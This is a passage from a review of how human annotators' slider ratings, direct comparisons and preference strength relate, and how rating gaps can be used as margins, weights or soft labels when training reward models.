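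However, the difference between 41.7 and 27.9 is a poor guide to how far apart the two cut-offs should be. A good cut-off separates the gaps on ties from the gaps on declared winners, and the gaps on ties were nearly the same in both formats, averaging 3.3 points in text and 3.9 in audio. With averages that low, no more than a third of readers' ties and two-fifths of listeners' ties could have had gaps of 10 or more. A low cut-off would probably suit both formats, perhaps slightly lower for audio because more of the declared winners there had small gaps.

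Tuning the cut-off to the average gap could lead a developer to count accidental slider movements as preferences. This might happen if the developer lowered the cut-off to match readers' average gap, which fell by about 10 points between the two sets of prompts. The voice, the spoken history and the mix of participants also changed the average, so one cut-off for all audio would have the same weakness as one cut-off for all ratings.

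The better part of the advice is to keep the continuous gap, because a developer can always apply a cut-off later. The experiment also suggests keeping the declared choice, which takes one more click. Without it, the researchers couldn't have known that people who barely moved their sliders still declared winners, or which small gaps participants meant as ties.

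## Where ratings and direct comparisons agree and where they conflict

Participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study chose between two responses moments after rating them. A harder test leaves time between the two tasks.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested ratings against direct comparisons with 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. The 720 prompts, each with two responses, came from an Anthropic dataset. In one task, annotators rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, picked one or neither, and said whether the better one was a little or much better. The same annotators did both tasks on the same items, at different times and in a different order.

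The earlier *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gave the two tasks to different people. Thirteen crowd workers rated responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared them in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three workers' answers to each question, rounding the average for ratings and taking the most common choice for comparisons. Both studies counted the higher-rated response as the winner and checked that result against the direct comparison.

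| | Same answer | Tie in one format only | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator did both tasks (720 pairs) | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Different annotators (500 pairs) | 41% | 45% | 14% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and comparisons conflict in about 60% of pairs. In three-quarters of those conflicts, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is much less serious than a reversal. But even when both formats produced a winner, it was the same response in only 66% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data the figure is roughly 80%, since about a fifth of the answers in each format were ties.

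Using different people probably explains part of this difference. When two of Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators judged the same pair in the same format, they gave the same answer 54% of the time with ratings and 59% with comparisons. One annotator's ratings and comparisons agreed with each other 60% of the time, about as often as two annotators using the same format agreed.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that agreement across formats is weaker than agreement within a format, and that the formats may measure different things. But this is true only after they drop the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. Before that, on a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, agreement between two annotators was 0.48 with ratings and 0.43 with comparisons, while agreement between one annotator's answers in the two formats was 0.54. Dropping those pairs almost guarantees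 higher agreement between annotators, which rises to about 0.7, while agreement across formats rises only to 0.59.

Neither study had annotators repeat a task in the same format, so some of the conflict may be ordinary inconsistency. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, the gap between an annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with her direct answer, counting both direction and degree. Their introduction calls this correlation strong and their results section calls it moderate. Inconsistency lowers a correlation in a predictable way:

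observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the correlations between an annotator's first and second answers in each format. If both were 0.8, the true correlation between the formats would be 0.69, and they would differ considerably. If both were 0.55, the true correlation would be 1, and the formats would measure the same thing with a lot of noise.

### What equal ratings hide

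An annotator who finds two recipes decent may rate both 3 out of 5, even though she would rather cook from the one that includes the oven temperature.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings and direct comparisons from the same annotators in one sitting. Annotators rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could answer that neither response was valid, but they couldn't call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases.

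That figure probably overstates how many preferences the ratings missed. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. Annotators who saw no difference had no tie option, so they might have picked "slightly better" for A or B at random. If three annotators all picked at random, they would all agree 25% of the time, and a two-to-one split would round to zero. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three would always agree, so the pair would always show a preference. Random picking could therefore account for much of the 45.5%.

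The helpfulness scores are also rounded averages, which creates ties that no annotator intended. For example, averages of 2.67 and 3.33 both become 3. The result is good evidence that equal scores in a finished dataset don't mean the responses are equally good, but it can't show how often a single annotator rates two responses equally despite preferring one.

Bansal and colleagues let workers declare a tie in direct comparisons, although the form told them to do so sparingly. Ratings tied in 41% of pairs, and direct comparisons tied in 31%. The comparison produced a winner in two-thirds of the pairs with tied ratings and in 70% of the pairs with unequal ratings, so tied ratings from one group of workers hardly predicted ties from the other. The winners among pairs with tied ratings are therefore weak evidence that workers had preferences their ratings missed.

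In HelpSteer2-Preference, tied helpfulness scores were more informative about whether annotators had a preference. The published percentages imply that annotators preferred one response to the other in about 90% of pairs with unequal scores and about 45% of pairs with equal scores.

Bansal and colleagues also had the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo rate and directly compare the responses in 42,000 pairs. Its ratings conflicted with its comparisons 58% of the time, so differences between people can't be the only source of conflict. But the model rated most responses 5 or 6, and 57% of pairs tied on ratings. Its ratings and comparisons favored opposite responses in only 9% of pairs.

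A slider from 1 to 100 should remove most of these ties, though accidental differences can then look like preferences.

### What annotators notice side by side

A finer rating scale wouldn't remove the conflict if annotators judge a response differently when they see it next to another. Someone who reads a single recipe may not notice that it leaves out the oven temperature until she sees a second recipe that includes it. Her rating of the first would then be too high to match her later choice, even on a finer scale.

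Bansal and colleagues also tested a format between separate ratings and direct choices, in which workers saw both responses in a pair together and rated each from 1 to 7. The winners conflicted with those from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, nearly as often as direct choices did. Both formats used the same scale, so the number of points on it can't explain the conflict. The researchers think annotators attend to different qualities when they judge responses together. That is plausible, but they didn't collect a second round of separate ratings, which might also have conflicted with the first in many pairs.

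They also asked a new group of workers to explain their answers. In one example, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Response 1 asked which of two people was better at peeling oranges. Response 2 told a long story about someone who refuses to share the juice, and then gave away the answer. Neither included a blank. The workers who rated the responses checked them against the instructions and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. But two of the three workers who compared them preferred the second, and one called the first "kind of boring in comparison".

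The two groups seem to have answered different questions. Workers who rate a response on its own judge how well it does the task, while workers who have to choose between two failures need some other way to separate them, such as which is more entertaining. In another example, both responses followed the instruction, and the workers who rated them separately gave them a 6 and a 7 and explained why each was good. The workers who compared them looked for differences, and most preferred the one rated 6.

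These explanations are only suggestive, because different people gave the ratings and the choices. Bansal and colleagues' account of the pattern also varies. They write in their abstract that annotators rate dense responses higher but prefer accurate ones in comparisons, whereas in the peeling example the dense response got the lower rating and won the comparison.

Ratings can still be right when they conflict with direct comparisons. Most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe see one answer, so a fault that annotators notice only when they see two answers side by side may never bother them. But a developer who wants to train a model to include the oven temperature needs annotators to notice when it is missing.

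The annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference, like PRISM's participants, could see both responses at once, which may be one reason their ratings and comparisons agreed so well.

### Gap size and stated strength

Even when ratings and comparisons agree on the winner, the rating gap may not match how much better the annotator says the winner is. In HelpSteer2-Preference, which has the most data on this, the difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference.

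That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities have a sign showing which response won, and agreement on the winner alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose ratings and comparisons always agreed on the winner, but the size of the rating gap was unrelated to the strength of the preference. If gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 were equally common, and so were the three grades of preference, the correlation would still be about 0.85.

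The breakdown by strength of preference is better evidence. Helpfulness ratings differed by 1 point in 58% of slight preferences, and by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of strong preferences, where annotators called one response much better.

A developer who has only the ratings has to infer the strength of a preference from the gap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a strong preference, and 93 of those have a gap of at least 3. If 60 of the 900 pairs with weaker preferences also have gaps that wide, only 61% of the wide gaps indicate a strong preference. The developer would therefore need to know how common wide gaps are among the weaker preferences.

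These figures also describe groups of annotators. The researchers averaged three answers for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs on which even the three most similar answers were far apart. On the same kind of 0-to-1 statistic as before, agreement between annotators was 0.49 for the raw preferences and 0.84 after this cleaning. A single annotator's rating gap would match her stated preference less closely, and Dsouza and Kovatchev's 0.55 is closer to what a developer should expect from one person doing the tasks on separate occasions.

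Dsouza and Kovatchev also report low agreement between people and language models on how much better one response is. For this part of the study, the researchers calculated how predictable the two responses were to each model and treated the difference as the model's preference, rather than having the models give ratings. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. Low agreement between that difference and a person's answer does not show whether a person's own rating gap matches her stated preference.

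### The 28-point difference in PRISM

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, report a much larger difference between people and an AI judge. PRISM's participants gave the responses they "chose" an average of 81.7 and the rest 54.1, a difference of about 28 points. When a language model, GPT-5 nano, predicted each rating from the same conversations, its predictions for the two groups differed by only about 5 points.

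Kirk and colleagues labeled the highest-rated response "chosen", so the human figure of 28 points follows from that definition and isn't independent evidence that people rate the responses they choose much higher.

Random ratings would produce an even larger difference. If a participant set each slider to a random position, the higher of two ratings would average about 67 and the lower about 33. With four responses, the highest would average 80 and the others 40. Across PRISM's mix of opening and later turns, the difference would be roughly 34 points. Real participants probably produced a smaller difference because they often rated similar responses, especially after the opening turn.

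The 28 points are the difference between the average rating of all the chosen responses and the average rating of all the others, so they aren't a typical gap between two responses to the same prompt either. An opening turn usually contributes one chosen response and three others.

The AI judge's 5-point difference is somewhat informative, because the judge's own scores didn't decide which responses counted as chosen. Its predictions correlated weakly with people's ratings, at 0.40. A judge with that accuracy would show a difference of about 0.4² × 28, or 4.5 points, if it spread its predictions no more widely than its accuracy justified. The small difference therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to predict one person's rating, and it doesn't show that the judge assessed the responses as nearly equal.

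Other analyses of PRISM use the same label. For example, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) counts the top-rated answer in each opening turn as beating the others.

### Choosing between snacks

In the laboratory study *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (2010), Krajbich, Armel and Rangel had hungry students rate snack foods one at a time and then choose between pairs of them. The larger the difference between two snacks' ratings, the more reliably and quickly the students chose the higher-rated one.

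The researchers explain this with a model in which noisy evidence builds up until one option is far enough ahead. In the basic version, the probability of choosing the better option follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. The model also predicts that deciding takes about 8% less time than it does for a tie when the lead is 1, and 40% less when it is 3. Krajbich and colleagues added attention to the model. They estimated that while a student looked at one snack, the other counted for about 30% of its value, so students tended to choose the snack they had looked at longer.

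In *Confidence in value-based choice* (2013), De Martino, Fleming, Garrett and Dolan asked participants to choose between two snacks, rate their confidence in each choice, and separately state what they would pay for each snack. Participants were more confident when the two prices were further apart and when they had decided quickly. For the same difference in price, they were also more likely to choose the snack they had priced higher when they were confident. A rating gap therefore seems to capture part of how firm a choice is, and asking about confidence can add information.

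All of these relationships could be weaker for long texts than for snacks. A student recognises a chocolate bar at once and knows how it tastes, while an annotator has to read 300 words and may miss an error in the middle. Her rating and her choice could then conflict because she noticed the error during only one of the two tasks.

Response time is especially unlikely to carry over unchanged as a measure of preference strength. An annotator who compares two long responses spends most of her time reading, so she may take longer over an easy choice between long responses than over a hard choice between short ones. Developers who use response times to judge the strength of a preference, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, need to account for the length of the responses.

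The students also had one main question, what they wanted to eat, whereas annotators have to weigh accuracy against tone and length, and may weigh them differently when they rate and when they choose. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that wider rating gaps still go with more agreement, but less strongly. On their seven-point scale, the average gap was 1.58 when the comparison produced the same winner as the ratings and 1.28 when it produced the opposite one. That difference is less than a third of a point, and both the ratings and the choices combined several people's answers.

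## Whether firm preferences repeat and whether other people share them

An annotator who firmly prefers one response should choose it again weeks later, after she has forgotten her first answer. If she was nearly indifferent, she could easily choose the other response the second time. Asking the same person again is therefore the strongest test of whether a wide rating gap reflects a firm preference.

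Agreement between people is a different test, because a person can be firm and alone.

### Why agreement can't replace repetition

An annotator's rating gap can be split into three parts:

gap = shared + personal + momentary

The shared part is the preference that people have in common. The personal part is what this annotator adds or subtracts every time she judges the pair. The momentary part is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. If S, P and M are the variances of these parts across many pairs, the correlation between one person's gaps on two occasions is

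(S + P)/(S + P + M)

and the correlation between two people's gaps is

S/(S + P + M)

The table compares two invented groups of annotators, assuming that the three parts are unrelated and follow bell curves centred on zero.

| | Annotators with steady personal tastes | Annotators who waver |
|---|---|---|
| Variances S, P and M | 200, 400 and 400 | 200, 0 and 800 |
| Same person favours the same response again | 70% of pairs | 56% of pairs |
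| Two people favour the same response | 56% of pairs | 56% of pairs |

A developer who only compared annotators with one another would see 56% agreement in both groups and couldn't tell the groups apart. Most of the disagreement in the first group comes from personal tastes that would show up again next month, whereas annotators in the second group have no personal tastes.

### Ten people, three days later

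*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of this kind. Its 87 participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on personal details about the participant. Participants rated one response as much better or slightly better than the other, or the two as about the same.

Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers.

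| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences repeated more often, as expected if people can report how firm their preferences are. But the difference could be due to chance. If strength had no effect on repetition, about one in six studies of this size would still find a difference at least this large in either direction. That estimate also assumes the 75 comparisons were independent, but they came from only ten people, so one or two participants who were both emphatic and consistent could have produced much of the difference. A study would need about 150 comparisons in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

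The scoring also lowers the repeat rate more for slight preferences than for strong ones. An answer counts as repeated only if the participant prefers the same response again, so a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a change, just as a reversal does. A slight preference needs to move only one step on this scale to become a tie, while a strong one needs to move two. Ties made up 18% of the answers in the main dataset, and someone who answered at random with that share of ties would repeat a preference only 41% of the time, rather than the 50% expected without ties. The 58.6% repeat rate for slight preferences is therefore probably better than guessing, though 29 comparisons are too few to be sure.

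Some participants may have remembered their first answers after only three days. If a much better response is also more memorable, memory would have raised the repeat rate for strong preferences more than for slight ones. The researchers also picked pairs whose responses differed substantially, so preferences between ordinary pairs might repeat less often.

The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences, because the slight ones had repeated so poorly. This left 291 of the 673 comparisons with a winner. It was a costly decision to base on 29 repeated comparisons, and a repeat rate of 58.6% doesn't make a label useless. Suppose a participant has a steady preference and each of her answers matches it with probability q. Her two answers agree when both match or both miss, so the chance of agreement is

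q² + (1 − q)²

A repeat rate of 73.9% gives a q of about 85%, and 58.6% gives about 71%. These figures are rough because the calculation counts every change of answer as a reversal. They suggest that a single "slightly better" answer matches the participant's steady preference about seven times in ten.

By the same calculation, a model that always predicted the steady preference would match about 85% of the answers. The trained model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences. The researchers describe this as approaching the 73.9% rate at which participants agreed with themselves, but the model has more room to improve than that comparison implies.

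Participants in the retest gave graded comparisons, not slider ratings. A rating gap might be a better predictor than a graded comparison of whether a preference repeats, because it has more steps, or a worse one, because it includes the errors of both ratings.

### Identical responses in PRISM

PRISM had no planned retest, but its models sometimes gave the same response to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues found 40 combinations of prompt and response that at least two different people had rated. Within each combination, the highest and lowest ratings were 35.4 points apart on average. For example, eight participants who wrote "hello" received the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and gave it ratings from 21 to 100.

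If the same numbers of raters had placed the slider at random, the range would have averaged about 42 points, so these participants agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. But many of the 40 cases are greetings, which give people little to judge. The range also widens when some people rate higher overall than others, so two people whose ratings of one response differ by 35 points might still agree about which of two responses is better.

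Kirk and colleagues also found 44 cases where one person had rated identical responses to the same prompt. The ratings differed by only 5.8 points on average, and by a point or less in half the cases.

The 5.8-point gap between duplicates shows roughly how precisely people place a slider, not how consistently they rate the same reply on separate occasions. The duplicates mostly arose when two closely related models, such as Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, gave the same reply to one message. The participant saw both copies on the same screen and only had to set the sliders level. Broukhim and colleagues found similarly small gaps when participants declared ties. Kirk and colleagues also treat the 5.8 points as a measure of slider precision, and use it to support their advice to count gaps below a cut-off of 5 to 10 points as ties.

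The contrast between 35.4 and 5.8 can't show how much of the disagreement between people comes from steady personal taste, because the rating conditions also differed. Different people rated the response in separate conversations, while the same person rated both copies at once.

### Ratings that swing

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) also searched PRISM for repeats and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They found 44 cases, a different set from Kirk and colleagues' 44, in which a participant's ratings of the same response from the same model differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35.

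Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by hand. In 25, mostly greetings and plain facts, they saw nothing anyone could have a real preference about. In 14, they think the participant made up a preference on the spot. For example, one participant asked whether Kanye West is a good role model and rated the model's neutral answer 87 and 54. They suggest that the answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, such as ratings of 47 and 1 for a reply that repeated the prompt. They classed the last case as a genuine but unsettled view.

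They link this to survey research from the 1960s, which found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. If annotators also build their judgments from whatever comes to mind, a wide rating gap could accurately record how strongly an annotator felt that day and still not last. For example, an annotator who notices that a neutral answer is evasive might rate it 40 points below the other answer. A month later, she might notice its balance and rate it 30 points above.

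The 44 cases show that such instability exists, but not how common it is. Ghafouri and colleagues kept only ratings that differed by at least 15 points, so every case is a large shift. The same 44 cases could have come from 50 repeats or 5,000. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't give a base rate.

Some of the cases may not be separate occasions. The two responses in PRISM's later turns come from the same model and can be identical. Several of the published prompts, such as "Do you want to change the topic?" and "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice," make sense only in the middle of a conversation. One participant rated identical replies to the thank-you message 100 and 50. Most likely, both replies were on one screen and she never moved the second slider from its starting position of 50. Three other published examples also include a 50.

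In their wider search for near-duplicates, 136 of the 683 pairs, or about one in five, differed by at least 15 points. That count is hard to reconcile with the average difference of 23.7 points mentioned earlier. Even if the other 547 pairs each differed by almost 15 points, the 136 would have to differ by about 59 points on average to produce that average. The 23.7 figure is therefore poor evidence of how noisy PRISM's ratings are.

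A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better estimate of how often large shifts occur, because the researchers didn't select its cases for inconsistency. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. In 71% of 281 cases, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other. In 17%, they were more than 30 points apart, including one case where an annotator gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

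Some annotators may have seen a real difference between the two wordings, and rating how harmful a prompt is differs from preferring one response to another. Still, the result suggests that large shifts occur regularly, though in a minority of ratings.

Consistent ratings show that an annotator's preference is stable, but not that the annotator is judging what the developer wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would give stable ratings, even if the developer meant something else. An annotator who always favours the longer response would also pass a retest.

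### When researchers swap the choice

A firm preference should also be hard to replace without the person noticing. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with 50 people, who each compared 20 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. After some comparisons, Wu showed participants one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

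Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 trials, or 9%. In one case, a participant had chosen an explanation of how the name "morning star" came to refer to Lucifer. The page then swapped in a different response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised that response as specific and accurate.

Participants who didn't report a swap may still have had a preference. The page showed only one response, without its A or B label, so they had to rely on memory to notice the change. Some may have noticed something odd and carried on. Nine people reported no swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu had language models compare each of the 200 explanations with both responses, then checked the results by hand. Of these explanations, 69 matched the response the participant had originally chosen, 42 matched the swapped one,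 and 71 were too vague to trace. Many participants therefore seem to have kept their original reasons even though they didn't object to the swap.

The experiment doesn't show whether people notice swaps more often when their preference is firm, because Wu never asked participants how strongly they preferred a response. The paper does report that preference strength matters, but only for language models acting as judges. It counts a model's preference as strong if the model picked the same response as the dataset's original annotator, so a model that was certain of a different choice would count as having a weak preference.

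Earlier experiments hint that people too notice more swaps when their preferences are stronger. Wu cites studies in which participants noticed 13% of swaps when they had chosen between photographs of faces, but a third to a half when the subject was their moral or political views. People probably hold firmer views on politics than on strangers' faces, but the studies also used different procedures. A better test would collect slider ratings before the swap and check whether participants notice more swaps when their ratings were further apart.

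Nobody in Wu's experiment judged a pair twice, so the share of swaps that went unreported (91%) doesn't measure how often preferences changed. A participant who missed a swap might still have picked the original response if shown both again.

### Going back and forth

Hesitation might reveal a weak preference without requiring a second judgment. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read before choosing. They blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed what each person read and in what order. Three annotators judged each of 1,000 pairs.

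Annotators went back and forth between the two responses about 18% of the time, and did so more often when they disagreed with each other about the winner. But rereading of any kind, including returning to the prompt or checking one response again, was more common when they agreed. When annotators reread something, the last thing they read was usually the response they chose, which suggests they were confirming a decision rather than struggling to make one.

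Other signs of hesitation differed only slightly. Annotators who disagreed spent 338 milliseconds per word on the responses, while those who agreed spent 315. A difference that small could help describe a large dataset, but it would be almost no help in interpreting a single judgment.

These results concern disagreement between people. De Langis and colleagues did not measure how firm each person's preference was or whether it would repeat. Two closely matched responses could make every reader hesitate and split the group. In that case, going back and forth between them would identify a difficult pair, but it wouldn't show that a particular annotator was unsure of her final choice.

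A preference may fail to repeat because the annotator read only part of a response the first time. In the reading records, annotators often skipped the end of a response, especially if they went on to reject it. For example, an annotator might stop halfway through a recipe because the introduction is tedious. If she reads to the end on another day, she may find the only clear instructions for the oven and change her mind. Her first preference could have been quite firm because she had read only half the text.

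The annotators' choices matched the label already in the dataset 59% of the time. Wu's participants, who judged pairs from the same collection, matched it 56% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own preferences more often, 68% of the time. Steady personal tastes would produce this gap, but the comparison can't establish that they did, because the retest used different people and more distinct pairs.

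### The missing experiment

None of these studies had the same people rate the same pairs on sliders weeks apart. In a fairly small experiment, fifty people could each rate 20 pairs and rate them again a month later, giving 1,000 repeated comparisons. In the second session, the researchers would mix the old pairs with new ones and reverse the order of the responses, so that a habit of favouring the second response wouldn't look like a stable preference.

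In the second session, participants would choose between the responses without rating them first. This avoids a weakness in Broukhim and colleagues' test, where participants could base each choice on the sliders they had just set. The researchers would then plot the size of the rating gap in the first session against the share of participants who chose the response they had rated higher.

If gaps measure decisiveness, the line should rise from near 50% at the smallest gaps to almost 90% at a gap of 40, under the noise levels assumed earlier. It might instead rise and then fall if many of the widest gaps come from people who drag the sliders to the ends without reading. If the 1,000 comparisons are sorted into five equal groups by gap size and treated as independent, each group's share would have a margin of error of about 6 or 7 percentage points. The true margin would be somewhat wider because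 each person supplies 20 comparisons.

The researchers should also set the cutoff between wide and narrow gaps separately for each annotator, or at least compare each annotator's wide gaps with their own narrow ones. Otherwise, they would count firm preferences as weak when an annotator uses only a small part of the scale, which would make gaps look less informative than they are.

Having annotators judge some pairs again at the end of the first session would help separate careless ratings from changes of mind. If gaps of 40 repeated 90% of the time after an hour but only 65% after a month, annotators would be making firm judgments that don't last. If they repeated 65% of the time at both points, many of the wide gaps would be unreliable from the start.

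The same experiment could test whether other people share firm preferences. All the participants would rate pairs from a common pool, so the researchers could plot a second line showing how often other people chose the response that an annotator favoured. If this line and the line for her own repeated choices both rose with the size of her rating gap, wide gaps would mostly indicate differences that nearly everyone sees. If only the line for her own choices rose, wide gaps would indicate preferences that are firm but personal.

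## How rating gaps are used in training and whether they help

A developer who collects slider ratings can ignore the size of the rating gap and train the reward model just on which response scored higher. To use the size of the gap, the developer has to decide how a wide gap should affect the reward model.

### Five ways to use a gap

Suppose an annotator rates response A above response B. Let L be the reward model's lead for A, or r_A − r_B, and let σ(L) be the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to a lead of L. Training on the choice alone gives the pair the usual penalty, or loss, of −ln σ(L). The developer can bring in the gap in five ways:

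- drop the pair if its gap is below a cut-off, and otherwise keep the plain loss
- subtract a margin m from the lead: −ln σ(L − m)
- multiply the loss by a weight w: −w ln σ(L)
- soften the label to a probability q that A is better: −q ln σ(L) − (1 − q) ln σ(−L)
- regress the lead on a target t: (L − t)²

The values of m, w, q and t all rise with the gap. The table applies each method to a pair for which the model's lead is 1. The settings are illustrations and don't all describe the same gap. A weight or target of 3 would suit a wide gap, and a 60% label a narrow one.

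| Method | Setting | Loss | Push on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice alone | None | 0.31 | +0.27 |
| Dropping | Gap below the cut-off | 0 | 0 |
| Margin | m = 1 | 0.69 | +0.50 |
| Weight | w = 3 | 0.94 | +0.81 |
| Soft label | q = 60% | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| Regression | t = 3 | 4 | +4 |

The push is how fast the loss falls as the lead grows. It matters more than the loss itself because training changes the scores in whichever direction lowers the loss, so a positive push widens the lead and a negative one narrows it.

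Adding a margin to the loss treats the rating gap as the strength of the preference. With a margin of 1, the model needs a lead of 2 to bring the loss back down to 0.31. Regression also treats the gap as strength, but it trains the model towards an exact lead. If the target is 3, regression would pull a lead of 5 back towards it, whereas a margin never penalises a lead for being too wide.

Weighting pairs by their rating gap makes pairs with larger gaps count more in training. A weight of 3 has the same effect as putting three copies of the pair in the dataset, so fitting that pair takes priority when the model can't fit every pair.

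Soft labels treat the rating gap as a measure of confidence in the preference. Suppose the label gives response A a 60% chance of being preferred, but the model scores A 1 point above B, which implies a 73% chance. Training then narrows the lead to about 0.4. Developers can apply the same idea more crudely by dropping pairs whose gap is below a cut-off and fully trusting the remaining labels.

Soft labels can misrepresent a preference that is small but certain. In the typo example, the annotator was certain that the corrected text was better but rated the two only 2 points apart. One way to make soft labels is to divide the gap by 20 and apply the Bradley–Terry curve. This gives 56% for a gap of 5 and 88% for a gap of 40, close to the repeat rates calculated earlier for an annotator with 12 points of noise per rating. For the typo, it gives 52%, so the model would learn that she was almost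 equally likely to choose either text, when she would choose the corrected one nearly every time. A small margin would describe her preference better.

Margins and weights can also change what the scores mean. If annotators choose recipes with a bulleted list 73% of the time, plain training gives those recipes a score lead of 1. A margin of 1 on every pair raises the lead to about 1.65, although the choices haven't changed. A weight of 3 on every pair leaves it at 1. But if annotators who like the list have wide rating gaps and their pairs get a weight of 3, while those who dislike it have narrow gaps and their pairs get a weight of 1, the lead rises to about 2.1. The developer may want this, since the first group cares more, but the scores no longer show what share of people would choose the list.

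### Margins and weights for graded comparisons

Developers have mostly tested these methods on graded comparisons, in which annotators themselves state how strongly they prefer a response. Touvron and colleagues added margins to the helpfulness reward model for Meta's chatbot Llama 2. Their annotators graded the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure, and the margin depended on the grade. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the margins made the reward model more accurate on pairs whose responses were easier to tell apart, and larger margins increased that accuracy further.

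The margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and larger margins did so more, as the formula would suggest. When the preferred response already scores 3 points higher than the other, the plain loss has a gradient of only 0.05 in magnitude, but adding a margin of 3 raises this to 0.5, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

A developer also has to decide how large a margin to set for each grade. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) writes the margin as αm, where m is the recorded strength and α is a scaling factor. With slider ratings, an α of 0.05 would turn a gap of 40 into a margin of 2. The developer has to train with several values to find out whether 2 is a good margin.

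In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues compared plain, margin and weighted losses on 6,766 pairs. They converted the grades "slightly better", "better" and "much better" to 1, 2 and 3, and used these numbers as either the margin or the weight. They built all the reward models from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model should score the better of two responses higher.

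| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.1 after training on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The rating-trained model already scored 93.0 before training on any comparisons, so only the weighted loss improved on it. The differences are small, and with this many tasks each score has a random error of about half a point. For each method, the researchers also reported the best of four saved versions, chosen using RewardBench itself. But weighting scored about a point higher than plain training from both starting points, which makes luck a less likely explanation. From the first starting point, weighting raised the score on difficult chat tasks from 80.3 to 83.5 but lowered it on reasoning tasks from 97.9 to 96.0.

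The researchers explain the weighted loss's advantage with an example in which annotators graded one response much better than the other, but the model scores it only 1 point higher. The margin loss is 2.13, against 0.94 for the weighted loss, and they argue that such a high loss on a correct prediction could drive the model away from it. This explanation seems doubtful, because the two losses have gradients of nearly equal size (0.88 and 0.81) and both would widen the gap between the model's scores.

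The two methods differ much more when the model makes a serious mistake. Suppose it scores the worse response 3 points higher. The margin loss then has a gradient of magnitude about 1, whether annotators rated the other response slightly better or much better. The weighted loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.95 for a slight preference and 2.86 for a strong one, so it puts more weight on correcting mistakes about strong preferences. Wang and colleagues add that annotators make fewer errors on strong preferences, which would make the weighted loss less sensitive to bad labels.

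Using preference strength made no clear difference when the researchers trained chatbots directly with DPO. On Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers to 500 difficult prompts with GPT-4's, the chatbots trained with the plain, margin and weighted versions of DPO scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, respectively. Each score has a margin of error of almost 3 points.

Each grade in this dataset combines several annotators' answers, so these results don't test the gap between one person's ratings. In the same project, the researchers also converted annotators' 1-to-5 ratings into pairs, with the higher-rated response as the winner, and trained another chatbot on them. That chatbot scored 32.6% on AlpacaEval, which also uses a language model as the judge, compared with 40.4% for a chatbot trained on the direct comparisons and 38.1% for the model before either kind of training.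 Both chatbots learned only from the direction of each preference, so this comparison doesn't test whether the size of the gap helps. But it does suggest that winners taken from coarse ratings can be worse training data than winners that annotators choose directly. A slider would produce fewer ties and might do better.

### Dropping or softening weak preferences

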